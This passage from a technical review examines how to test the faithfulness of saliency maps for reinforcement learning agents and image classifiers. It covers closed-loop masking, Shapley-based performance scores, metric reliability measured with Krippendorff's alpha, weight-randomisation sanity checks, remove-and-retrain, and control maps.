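3. Mask the $k$ highest-ranked features.
4. Give the masked observation to the agent, carry out the action it chooses, and let the environment produce the next observation.
5. Continue until the episode ends, and record the return.
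6. Repeat with other seeds, with several values of $k$ including zero, and with random masks of the same size.

If $J_{\text{map}}(k)$ and $J_{\text{rand}}(k)$ are the mean returns with the two kinds of mask, the loss due to the ranking is

$$\Delta(k)=J_{\text{rand}}(k)-J_{\text{map}}(k)$$

Suppose an agent scores 400 points with nothing masked, 380 with 50 random pixels masked and 150 with the saliency map's top 50 masked. Masking itself accounts for 20 points of the loss, and the choice of pixels accounts for the other 230. In the insertion version, the experimenter masks everything except the top $k$ features, and a good map should give a higher return than a random one.

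The experimenter has to recompute the saliency map during play, because one changed action is enough to put the ball and the paddle in different places than in any recording. The experimenter also has to compute the map from the unmasked observation, because the masked one already lacks the important features.

Random masks need more care as a control here than in a test on stored states. A map's mask can follow the ball from frame to frame, so the agent never sees the ball. A random mask that changes at every step hides the ball only for a moment, so even a mediocre map could reduce the reward more. A fairer control would use masks that the same method produced in a different episode. These have the right shape and move realistically, but usually cover the wrong things. They would still cover fixed objects such as the score display, so this control understates a map's faithfulness when the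 agent relies on those objects.

Recomputing the map at every step can take a lot of compute. With 3,000 masks per RISE map, an episode of 1,000 steps needs 3 million runs of the network, and 20 episodes at each of five values of $k$ need 300 million. Updating the map only every few steps would take less compute, but the mask would then lag behind moving objects.

### When the output and the return disagree

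Masking part of an observation can change an agent's action without reducing its reward. For example, a Breakout agent might move left with a probability of 0.9 when the ball has just bounced off the paddle and is moving up. Masking some bricks might lower this probability to 0.2, so that the agent usually stays where it is. A stored-state test would record a large drop. But if the ball takes 40 frames to come back and the paddle can cross the screen in 20, the agent can still return the ball and lose no points.

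A stored-state test can underrate a feature that the agent uses. For example, an agent that drives a car may use a lane marking to stay centred. In recorded play, the car is nearly always in the middle of the lane, where the right action is to go straight. Without the marking, the agent still goes almost straight, with an error of only 0.05 degrees per step, so the test would rank the marking near the bottom.

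In a closed-loop test, the error accumulates. At 20 metres per second and ten steps per second, the car drifts sideways by about $0.0009\,n^2$ metres in $n$ steps, or 1.5 metres after 41 steps (about four seconds). The agent doesn't correct the drift because it can't detect the drift without the marking. A skilled agent rarely gets into the situations where such a feature matters, so its recorded play contains little evidence of the feature's importance.

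### What else affects the return

The loss of return depends on more than the quality of the map, partly because small errors compound. If masking gives the agent a probability $\varepsilon$ of a fatal mistake at each step, it survives $n$ steps with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over 200 steps, this is 13 per cent for $\varepsilon=0.01$, 1.8 per cent for $\varepsilon=0.02$ and 0.004 per cent for $\varepsilon=0.05$. A map whose masks cause a 5 per cent error rate has found more important features than one whose masks cause a 2 per cent rate, but the agent fails almost every time with either, so the experimenter should include values of $k$ small enough that the agent still succeeds fairly often.

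Mistakes also take the agent into states it never saw in training, where it may play badly whatever the experimenter masks. The masked screens are themselves off-distribution, which may cause further errors. The loss of reward therefore partly measures how robust the agent is. This is less of a problem when comparing two maps on one agent than when comparing two agents.

The agent may also make up for a bad move a few seconds later, in which case the return does not reflect how masking the feature affected that move.

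Masking for a short time limits the compounding. The experimenter saves the simulator's state at various points in normal play, masks the top features for, say, ten steps from each point, and then lets the agent finish the episode with full observations. Running the same episode without masks gives the reference return. The result depends on how long the masking lasts, so it makes sense to try several lengths.

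### Contributions to an action and to performance

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) presents SVERL, a framework that uses Shapley values to score each feature's contribution to the agent's action and, separately, to its performance. The action scores divide the probability of taking the action among the features. The performance scores divide the expected return of an agent that can see only some features.

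Let $\pi_C$ be the agent's policy when it knows only the features in the set $C$. The local version of the performance score limits what the agent sees in one state $s$:

$$v_{\text{local}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[G \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{use } \pi_C \text{ in } s \text{ and } \pi \text{ elsewhere}\big]$$

Here $G$ is the return. The global version uses $\pi_C$ in every state, like a closed-loop test that masks the same features throughout. Beechey and colleagues obtain $\pi_C$ with the conditional sampling described earlier, so the network never receives an unusual input. But the resulting policy reconstructs how the agent might act, and the real network could respond differently to a masked screen.

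Their 2025 paper puts numbers on the road-sign example. Each turn costs the car 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction, the return is 8 whichever way the car turns. At the second, the correct turn gives a return of 9, while the wrong one takes the car off the map and gives −1. For a car that follows the arrow when it is visible and otherwise turns at random, the arrow makes these contributions:

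| Junction | Probability of the turn taken | Return |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 5 |

The arrow influences the action equally at both junctions, but the car needs it only at the second. A perturbation test that tracked the action probability could not distinguish the junctions, as Beechey and colleagues show by scoring behaviour and outcomes separately.

The 2023 paper also has examples in which a value function is misleading. In one small grid, the best move is always north. Shapley values for the Q-value give the vertical coordinate a contribution of −0.5 in one state, although the agent gets a return of 8 whatever it sees. In a game of noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, the agent has to block a line. It always draws, so its optimal value function is zero in every state and no square contributes to it. The performance scores, however, credit the opponent's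 two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

More information can also make an agent do worse. In a taxi simulation, the agent must pick up a passenger before driving to a destination. If it knows the destination but not where the passenger is, it becomes more likely to drive to the destination first, and Beechey and colleagues find that the destination contributes negatively to performance. Masking the destination as well as the passenger's location could therefore raise the return. A closed-loop test that counts only losses would penalise a map for ranking the destination highly, even though the agent uses the destination.

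These scores measure only a feature's value as information. *BXRL* (2026) points out that SVERL can give zero importance to a feature that strongly affects the environment if no decision depends on knowing it. For example, a headwind might slow a car on every route. Masking the wind reading wouldn't change the car's return, but stopping the wind would. Closed-loop masking has the same limitation.

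Calculating the performance scores exactly is practical only for small problems. Even a code-breaking game with eight features and 53 states has $2^8\times 53=13{,}568$ combinations of state and visible features, each with its own expected return. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* trains neural networks to estimate all these returns together, and reached a mean squared error below 0.01 in this game. Its tests on larger versions of the game explained only the choice of action, and those versions had at most 36 features, far fewer than the number of pixels on an Atari screen.

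### Closed-loop deletion and insertion on a robot policy

Kim and Park ran deletion and insertion in closed loop in *IMPACT-VLA*, the robot study mentioned earlier. The policy, OpenVLA-OFT, is a pretrained model that turns camera images, joint readings and a written instruction into movements. The 30 tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation problems. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the study measures the loss of task success rather than the loss of accumulated reward.

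Kim and Park rank blocks instead of pixels. A block is one of four inputs (the third-person camera, the wrist camera, the joint readings or the instruction) during one phase of a task. To find the phases, they recorded one successful run of each task and divided it into three to six parts at points where the robot's actions changed sharply. They then moved each boundary to the nearest moment when the policy reads new input, which it does every eight actions. This gives 12 to 24 blocks per task. A ranking can show that the robot needs its wrist camera in the second phase, but not what it needs to see in the image.

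Kim and Park ranked the blocks by their Shapley values for task success, which they estimated by adding blocks in 128 random orders. For a task with 20 blocks, that takes 2,688 simulated attempts, compared with over a million to try every subset once. On small artificial games with known Shapley values, the rankings estimated from 128 orders had correlations above 0.89 with the exact rankings.

The deletion test replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks with average values and reran the task from the same starting position. During the rerun, the robot's camera images reflected its altered actions instead of coming from the recording. The insertion test kept only the one to five highest-ranked blocks and replaced the rest. The ranking stayed fixed during each run, unlike in the pixel algorithm above.

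The table gives the area under each curve, with 95 per cent intervals from resampling the tasks. Deletion measures the success lost and insertion measures the success regained, so higher is better for both.

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value for success | 0.810 (0.746 to 0.861) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.163) |
| Shapley value within one phase | 0.796 (0.743 to 0.846) | 0.082 (0.035 to 0.144) |
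| Loss of success from replacing one block | 0.780 (0.697 to 0.851) | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035) |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 (0.548 to 0.777) | 0.030 (0.002 to 0.062) |
| Random | 0.278 (0.228 to 0.325) | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.009) |

The Shapley ranking did better than the ranking by immediate change in action on both tests. Their intervals on the deletion test overlap, but every method was tested on the same tasks, and the intervals for the paired differences exclude zero.

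The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because the Shapley ranking and the test both measure success after the same replacement, so the ranking partly repeats the experiment that evaluates it. A much simpler ranking, based on success after replacing one block at a time, did about as well on deletion. It did poorly on insertion, perhaps because it measures each block's value only when all the others are available and so can't show which blocks are useful on their own.

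All the insertion scores are low because the robot almost always failed. It had at most five intact blocks out of 12 to 24, which would leave most tasks with long periods of little useful input. Kim and Park caution that the scores only compare rankings under limited information. Neither ranking found a small set of inputs that was enough for the task, despite the large ratio between their scores (0.104 to 0.030).

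Kim and Park also studied how the robot recovers. In about 31 per cent of the pairs of blocks from different phases, the two blocks seemed partly redundant. In these pairs, the later block raised the success rate by an average of 0.025 when the earlier block was intact and 0.082 when it was not. They had selected the pairs for this pattern, so an increase was expected, but its size shows how much a later input can compensate for an earlier loss.

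In 62.5 per cent of a smaller set of redundant pairs, the later input helped to preserve task success without returning the robot to its original path. Even if replacing a block causes little loss, the robot may have been using that block and found another way to finish.

The study covers one policy in one simulator and takes its phases from a single successful run of each task. Nobody seems to have published a similar closed-loop comparison of pixel maps for reinforcement learning agents.

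### Removing time steps instead of features

Cheng and colleagues distinguish methods that rank the features of an observation from methods that rank the time steps of an episode. Researchers often test either kind by removing the top-ranked items and measuring the loss of performance. Removing a time step requires no masking, because the agent takes a random action at that step instead.

StateMask, one of the methods in the survey, trains a second network to choose when the agent should act at random, while keeping the final reward as close as possible to normal. Steps where random actions do little harm count as unimportant. EDGE and AIRS instead use recorded episodes to estimate which steps are important, so their accuracy depends on which situations the recordings contain.

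If a Pong agent acts randomly just before the ball reaches its paddle, it should lose many points, but if it acts randomly just after the ball has bounced away, it should lose few. This would show when the agent's decisions matter, but not whether it was relying on the ball, its own paddle or the opponent. Randomizing actions at chosen time steps therefore can't validate a saliency map. Masking the ball for the whole episode shows that the agent needs to see the ball at some point, but not when.

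An experimenter can mask the top features only during the critical steps. As a baseline, random actions at the same steps show how much reward the agent loses when it decides without any information. If masking the ball reduces the reward as much as acting at random does, the agent has no good substitute for seeing the ball at those steps.

Kim and Park's blocks combine time and features in a similar way. They used several rankings to choose the most important of the four inputs, then replaced that input and measured the fall in the success rate. The fall was 0.915 when the ranking ignored time, 0.931 with phases of equal length and 0.948 with phases that followed changes in the robot's actions. Dividing the task into phases therefore helped them only slightly in identifying the most important input.

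### Changing the game instead of the screen

An experimenter can also edit the game itself so that it draws a normal screen. Atrey and colleagues did this to test what people infer from saliency maps. They surveyed 90 papers, 11 of which made the 46 claims described earlier. All 46 claims equated the highlighted areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also suggested what it had learned. Three claims were backed by further experiments, one using more saliency maps from other runs and two altering the input to see how the agent would respond. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

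Atrey and colleagues propose stating each claim in three parts: the objects that the map highlights, what the agent has learned about them, and the behaviour that results. For the tunnel in Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and so steers the ball towards it. The experimenter then changes the game in a way that should leave the claim true, and checks whether the saliency pattern stays the same. The study applied three types of saliency map to A2C agents in ToyBox, a version of the Atari games with editable objects.

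Besides mirroring the bricks in Breakout, the researchers shifted them sideways. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, so it depended on where the tunnel was. This is evidence against the agent having a general ability to recognise tunnels. But the researchers measured only saliency here, not where the agent sent the ball. A closed-loop version would move the tunnel and record how often the ball went through it.

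In the Amidar score experiment, the agent kept playing for up to 1,000 time steps in each of 50 samples per condition. Because the reward changed while the score display stayed about as salient, Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the maps were wrong, because an agent can depend equally on a correct score and a false one and be misled only by the false one.

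They also tested whether enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. In 1,000 frames of normal play, saliency rose as one enemy came closer (a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency) but fell as another did (0.119). The paper also gives a correlation of −0.298 for a third enemy, but with a p-value of 0.35, which is impossible for 1,000 frames if the test treats them as independent. The correct figure is probably −0.0298. When the researchers instead moved the enemies, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039. This is good evidence that the agent does not pay more attention to nearby enemies, at least if these maps are used to measure attention.

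Huber and colleagues object that people have to inspect the maps both to form such hypotheses and to check them, so a hypothesis may fail because the reader misinterpreted the map. For example, an accurate map could highlight a tunnel because the agent responds to bricks in that part of the screen, and the reader could wrongly infer that the agent aims at tunnels. The experiments therefore test the map and its interpretation together. They are useful for checking a particular explanation of an agent's behavior, but they can't rank saliency methods by faithfulness.

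Editing the game can also change the task. Deleting a ghost from Pac-Man hides it from the agent but also removes the danger it poses, so the return may rise even if the agent used the ghost's position in every decision. To measure the value of seeing the ghost, the experimenter should remove it from the agent's observation but leave it in the game, where it can still catch Pac-Man.

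## How reliable the resulting rankings are

A ranking of saliency methods can go wrong if the metric is unreliable, so that the ranking changes when an experimenter repeats the test on other inputs or with slightly different settings. It can also go wrong if the metric is invalid, meaning that it measures something other than faithfulness. For example, a metric that always ranked the map with the brightest centre first would be reliable but invalid. Reliability is easier to test, because testing validity requires knowing which features the model uses.

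Tomsett and colleagues tested the reliability of AOPC and of the correlation measure $F$. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored saliency maps for all 10,000 test images. They made the maps with four methods: the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, deep Taylor decomposition (a form of relevance propagation) and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. They added a fifth map from a Sobel edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness and does not use the network. For AOPC, they replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with either the dataset mean or random colours.

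### Opposite rankings from the two removal orders

With MoRF removal, gradient times input scored best when the replacement was the mean, and SHAP scored best when it was random colours. LeRF removal reversed the ranking, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scoring best and gradient times input scoring worst. An edge detector can't be faithful to a network it never uses, so a good LeRF score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

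Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the mean removes little information. Second, SHAP and gradient times input give negative scores to pixels that count against the class. LeRF removes those pixels first, which should raise the class probability, but the network was already more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, so the probability had little room to rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80 per cent, both methods did better than a random order.

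The first cause could easily affect Atari agents. Much of the screen is often black, and blacking out black pixels changes nothing, so any map that ranks the empty background last will do well on LeRF. The second cause applies to action probabilities close to 1 but not to Q-values, which have no upper limit.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether different images produce the same ranking of methods. They treated each image as a rater and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

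$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and negative if they disagree systematically.

Suppose three methods rank 1, 2, 3 on one image and 1, 3, 2 on another. The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between each method's two ranks, $(0+1+1)/3=0.67$. The average squared difference over all pairs of the six ranks is 1.6, so Krippendorff's alpha is $1-0.67/1.6=0.58$. With thousands of images and no ties, alpha computed this way almost equals the average Spearman correlation between two images' rankings.

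The table gives the results for $F$, and for AOPC after 100 removals.

| Metric | Mean, with edge detector | Mean, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Correlation $F$ | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No alpha value exceeded 0.48, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. Even 0.48 is inflated, because the edge detector, a control map, consistently ranked low on MoRF and so increased the agreement. Studies should exclude control maps when computing alpha.

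A low alpha is a serious problem for someone who wants to know which map to trust for one decision. It matters less for an average over many inputs. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over $n$ independent raters:

$$\alpha_n=\frac{n\alpha}{1+(n-1)\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.13$, the reliability of the average ranking is above 0.99 for 10,000 images, 0.80 for 26 and 0.60 for ten. The average ranking for this classifier should be highly repeatable, even though the ranking for any one new image is nearly unpredictable. An agent's average ranking is less reliable, because a thousand consecutive states may carry as little information as a few dozen independent ones.

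### Agreement between metrics

If two metrics both measure faithfulness, images that score well on one should tend to score well on the other. Tomsett and colleagues computed the correlation between metrics across images, separately for each type of map. Between $F$ and MoRF, the correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. Between MoRF with random colours and MoRF with the mean, they ranged from 0.57 to 0.77, which is higher but still low for two versions of the same metric.

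The correlations between MoRF and LeRF, from 0.11 to 0.77, are harder to interpret because a low LeRF score is good and the paper doesn't say whether it reversed the sign. If it didn't, the 0.77 for SHAP means that images with good MoRF scores had bad LeRF scores. This would happen if the network easily lost confidence in some images regardless of which pixels were perturbed first. The results for frogs fit this explanation, since their maps generally had better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than those of other classes.

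All these numbers come from one classifier, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not as estimates for other models. Huber and colleagues found that the replacement value also matters for agents in the Atari benchmark, but they don't report alpha. It can be roughly estimated from their published averages by treating each game as one rater of the seven original saliency methods. With black insertion, this gives an alpha of about 0.70 for the Q-value and 0.47 for the advantage. With noise, alpha is about 0.13 for the Q-value and 0.06 for the advantage.

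These values should be higher than those for single images, because each rater is already an average over 1,000 states. The two noise tests are therefore very inconsistent. Even the 0.70 may not reflect faithfulness. Part of it comes from Noise Sensitivity ranking last or second to last in every game, perhaps because it blurs the screen while the test and most of the other methods use black. With only one agent for each of the four games, the calculation also can't separate differences between games from differences between agents.

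### Randomising the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that needs no perturbation curve, the layer-by-layer randomisation described earlier for DQN agents. If a map hardly changes once the learned weights are gone, it can't explain what the network learned. In a second version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the rest intact.

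Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers were randomised, and its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector. For two other methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. With one of them, gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to about zero when signs were included.

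On the DQN agents, Noise Sensitivity's maps barely depended on the output layer. They depended on it more when Huber and colleagues changed the method to score only the chosen action. Replacing the method's blur with black made little difference, so the original scoring rule is the likely cause of the weak dependence.

A short calculation suggests why the rule has this effect. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in the last hidden layer when the experimenter perturbs a region, and $w_a$ the output weights for action $a$. Noise Sensitivity computes

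$$S=\frac12\sum_a (w_a\cdot\Delta h)^2$$

If the output weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score for $n$ actions is $\tfrac{n\sigma^2}{2}\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$. The map then mostly shows how much each region affects the hidden layer, and a new set of random output weights gives a similar map. The score for a single action, $w_{\hat a}\cdot\Delta h$, depends on the direction of $\Delta h$ and therefore on the particular weights.

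Passing the test is not enough to show that a map is faithful. A program could draw a random map using the network's weights as the seed for a random number generator. This worthless map would pass perfectly because it would change completely whenever a weight changed. A gradient map can also pass merely because it became noisier. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients.

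A failed sanity check also needs careful interpretation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed a version of the test in which each image had two objects and only one determined the label. When an image has a single prominent object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. Atari screens can cause the same problem, because a method that blacks out patches gives an empty black area a score of zero for any network.

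The measure used to compare saliency maps can mislead, as LIME's results illustrate. In the Atari tests, LIME's maps looked very similar before and after randomisation on a measure that compares histograms of edge directions in small cells of the map, but rank correlation and structural similarity showed that the maps had changed. Huber and colleagues think this is because LIME divides a given screen into the same superpixels each time. The superpixels' scores change, but their borders stay in place, and the histograms record the borders. An experimenter could check this by giving the superpixels random scores. If those maps are just as similar on the histogram measure, the high similarity gives no information about the network.

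The test is still useful for ruling out unfaithful maps, because a map that stays the same for every set of weights can't be faithful to any of them. It also needs no replacement value beyond any that the saliency method itself uses.

### Tuning a method on the metric that judges it

Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings, such as patch sizes and numbers of masks, chose among them by insertion score, and then compared the tuned methods by the same score. There is a good case for choosing settings by score. Researchers often adjust them by hand until the maps look reasonable, which favours maps that convince people. Default settings designed for photographs could also make a good method look bad on an 84 by 84 game screen.

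A long search can pick settings that scored well by luck. If many settings are equally good and their scores differ only by noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 10 will score about $1.5\sigma$ above the true value on average, and the best of 2,000 about $3.4\sigma$. The number of settings tried varied widely between methods. Noise Sensitivity had 10, SARFA 20 and Occlusion 40, and the rest were divided among RISE and the three LIME variants.

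Scoring the chosen settings on new states removes this advantage. The final test used 1,000 states per game, but the ten tuning states were apparently among the 1,000 for Pac-Man. Ten states and their near-duplicates can't change an average over 1,000 much, so the effect on the Pac-Man results is probably small. The other three games weren't used for tuning, so their results fairly test whether the settings work for new agents and are better evidence than the Pac-Man results.

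Evaluating on new states doesn't correct for settings that happen to suit the insertion test. A patch size might score well because it makes the test uncover the screen in convenient pieces, and it would keep this advantage on any state and with any agent. Detecting this requires a different kind of test, such as editing the game or measuring the loss of reward.

Two other choices affected the comparison. Huber and colleagues only accepted settings that took at most three seconds per map, which excluded Occlusion's best setting, a single-pixel patch. It had a tuning score of 6.76, compared with 2.33 for the two-pixel patch they used. They also added grey Occlusion and blurred SARFA after the original versions had done badly with noise. The added versions help explain why the originals failed, but their high scores need to be confirmed on agents that did not influence the decision to add them.

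### Training maps to maximise the score

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, go much further than tuning. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to draw maps that score well on insertion and deletion. The classifier itself stays unchanged. If the decision function $f$ is the probability of the originally predicted class and $x_{\text{top }k}$ is the image with only its $k$ highest-ranked features visible, the insertion area for $d$ features is

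$$\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x_{\text{top }k})$$

Ra-NEM's training objective is an average over all values of $k$, so a random $k$ gives an unbiased estimate of it. At each training step, Ra-NEM picks several values of $k$, hides all but the top $k$ features, and adjusts the network that produces the saliency map to raise the class probability. Selecting the top $k$ is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth version instead.

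Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others. They scored nine methods on four classifiers by insertion area minus deletion area, where higher is better. Ra-NEM had the highest average score, 0.494.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier relative of Ra-NEM) |
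| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. Its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over Integrated Gradients on the transformer are the only two that the paper does not claim are highly statistically significant. When Møller and colleagues retrained Ra-NEM five times on ResNet50, it scored between 0.581 and 0.602, so the 0.607 in the main results is slightly lucky, but all five runs beat RISE.

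The test images were new, so Ra-NEM didn't simply memorise good maps. But the main test's replacement values, black and blur, were also used in training, along with noise. The strongest evidence against overfitting comes from a smaller experiment on ConvNeXt, where a version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on the test with black and blur, almost the same as the 0.468 for the version trained with all three. Ra-NEM also passed the weight-randomisation test, with an average rank correlation of 0.051 between maps before and after randomisation.

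A high score therefore shows that Ra-NEM finds small sets of pixels that preserve the classifier's output when the rest of the image is missing. That is enough for someone who defines faithfulness this way, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on the same pixels in the intact image. A network trained to raise the class probability may find pixels that work especially well on a blank or blurred background. In several examples, Ra-NEM highlighted the outline of an animal or a tool. The classifier may rely on outlines, or an outline may be the way to make it recognise an object with the fewest pixels when most of the image is missing. The insertion score can't distinguish these explanations because it would be high in either case.

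Møller and colleagues tested only image classifiers. If the same training were applied to a DQN's Q-value, the map-drawing network could learn to show rewards and hide enemies, because partly uncovered game screens can have much higher Q-values than the full screen. Training the network to keep the Q-value close to the full screen's would be safer than training it to maximize the Q-value.

### Control maps for agents

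A control map ignores the network, so its score shows how well a map can do without any information about the model. A random order is the standard control, but it is easy to beat on a game screen that is mostly empty. These alternatives are more demanding:

| Control | Pixels it ranks first | Simple explanation for a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | None in particular | Any removal changes the output |
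| Edge detector | Outlines of objects, walls and digits | The map finds visual detail |
| Frame difference | Pixels that changed since the previous frame | The map finds movement |
| Object mask | Every pixel that belongs to a game object | The map separates objects from background |

The frame difference is especially useful in games like Pong and Breakout, where the moving objects are also the important ones. An object mask gives many pixels the same score, so the experimenter should shuffle the order of pixels within each object and average the results over several shuffles.

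A saliency map that only ties with a control may still be faithful. For example, if an agent uses only the ball and its paddle, a faithful map would look much like the frame difference. Testing agents that rely on different features can help distinguish faithful maps from unfaithful ones. In the Breakout study that compared learning algorithms, the QR-DQN agents depended on the colour of the bricks and the PPO agents did not. A control map for a given screen is the same for both kinds of agent, whereas a faithful map should change with the agent and beat the control on at least one of them.

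### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with unfamiliar inputs. They replace the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour in every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy should come from lost information.

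With a random 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the original ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a classifier retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original fall therefore came from the images being unlike those the classifier was trained on. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking on this retraining test.

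ROAR takes a lot of computation even for classifiers. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) trained 120 networks to cover 8 methods, 5 removal levels and 3 repeats, and used CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long. For agents, 7 methods with 5 levels and 5 seeds would require 175 training runs per game. At 4 days per run, that would take about 700 days on one processor. The experimenter would also need a saliency map for every observation during training. At 3 seconds per map, 10 million observations would add almost a year to each run.

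The result would also be hard to interpret. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the maps, and *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more a measure of which features matter in the dataset. Suppose an agent infers its situation from the score display, and a faithful map ranks the display first. A new agent trained without the display could learn to count the remaining bricks and earn the same reward. The faithful map would then score poorly on ROAR. The new agent also visits different states, and its reward depends on its random seed, so a difference in reward may be unrelated to the map.

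The mask can also reveal what it is supposed to hide. For example, if a grey patch covers the ball in every frame, the new agent can learn to follow the patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR also has a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing alone brought the ROAR results of its own maps level with those of the two best methods.

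A version that needs less compute would train a network to copy the original agent's actions from masked recordings. This requires no new play, avoids the noise in the reward, and measures how much information about those actions remains on the screen. It still wouldn't show which of that information the original agent used.

### Environments with a known answer

The most direct way to test a metric's validity is to use a model whose relevant features are known. *AttributionLab* (2023) designs both the images and the network so that every pixel of certain coloured patches affects the output equally. It cautions that passing such a test doesn't prove that a saliency method is faithful.

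Researchers can add an artificial feature to a set of labelled photographs and require a classifier to use it. Huber and colleagues explain that this is harder with agents, because an agent has no such dataset and it isn't obvious how a long-term policy should respond to an artificial feature. The hint-pixel experiment avoided these problems by training agents to copy a strong player's moves.

A small game with a hand-written policy would also avoid this problem. Suppose a ball falls down a 10 by 10 screen and a network with hand-set weights moves a paddle towards the ball's column. The screen shows the score, but the network gives those pixels zero weight. The experimenter can give the metric a correct map, one with half the ball missing and one that highlights the score, and check whether it ranks them in that order. This tests the metric without involving any saliency method.

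Even here, the correct answer depends on the replacement value, because an empty square painted white would look like a second ball. The answer is even less certain for a trained agent, because the game's designer controls what information is available but not which part of it the agent learns to use.

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) provide a known answer for checking saliency methods on a much larger scale, though for the console rather than the agent playing it. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 in software that supports gradient methods and exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator on all 64 games tested. Researchers can use a saliency method to identify which byte of memory or joystick input produced a pixel, then check the result against the machine's actual workings. This tests the method on a complex system, but people wrote the console's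 program, and a method that explains it correctly may still fail on a network that learned to play.
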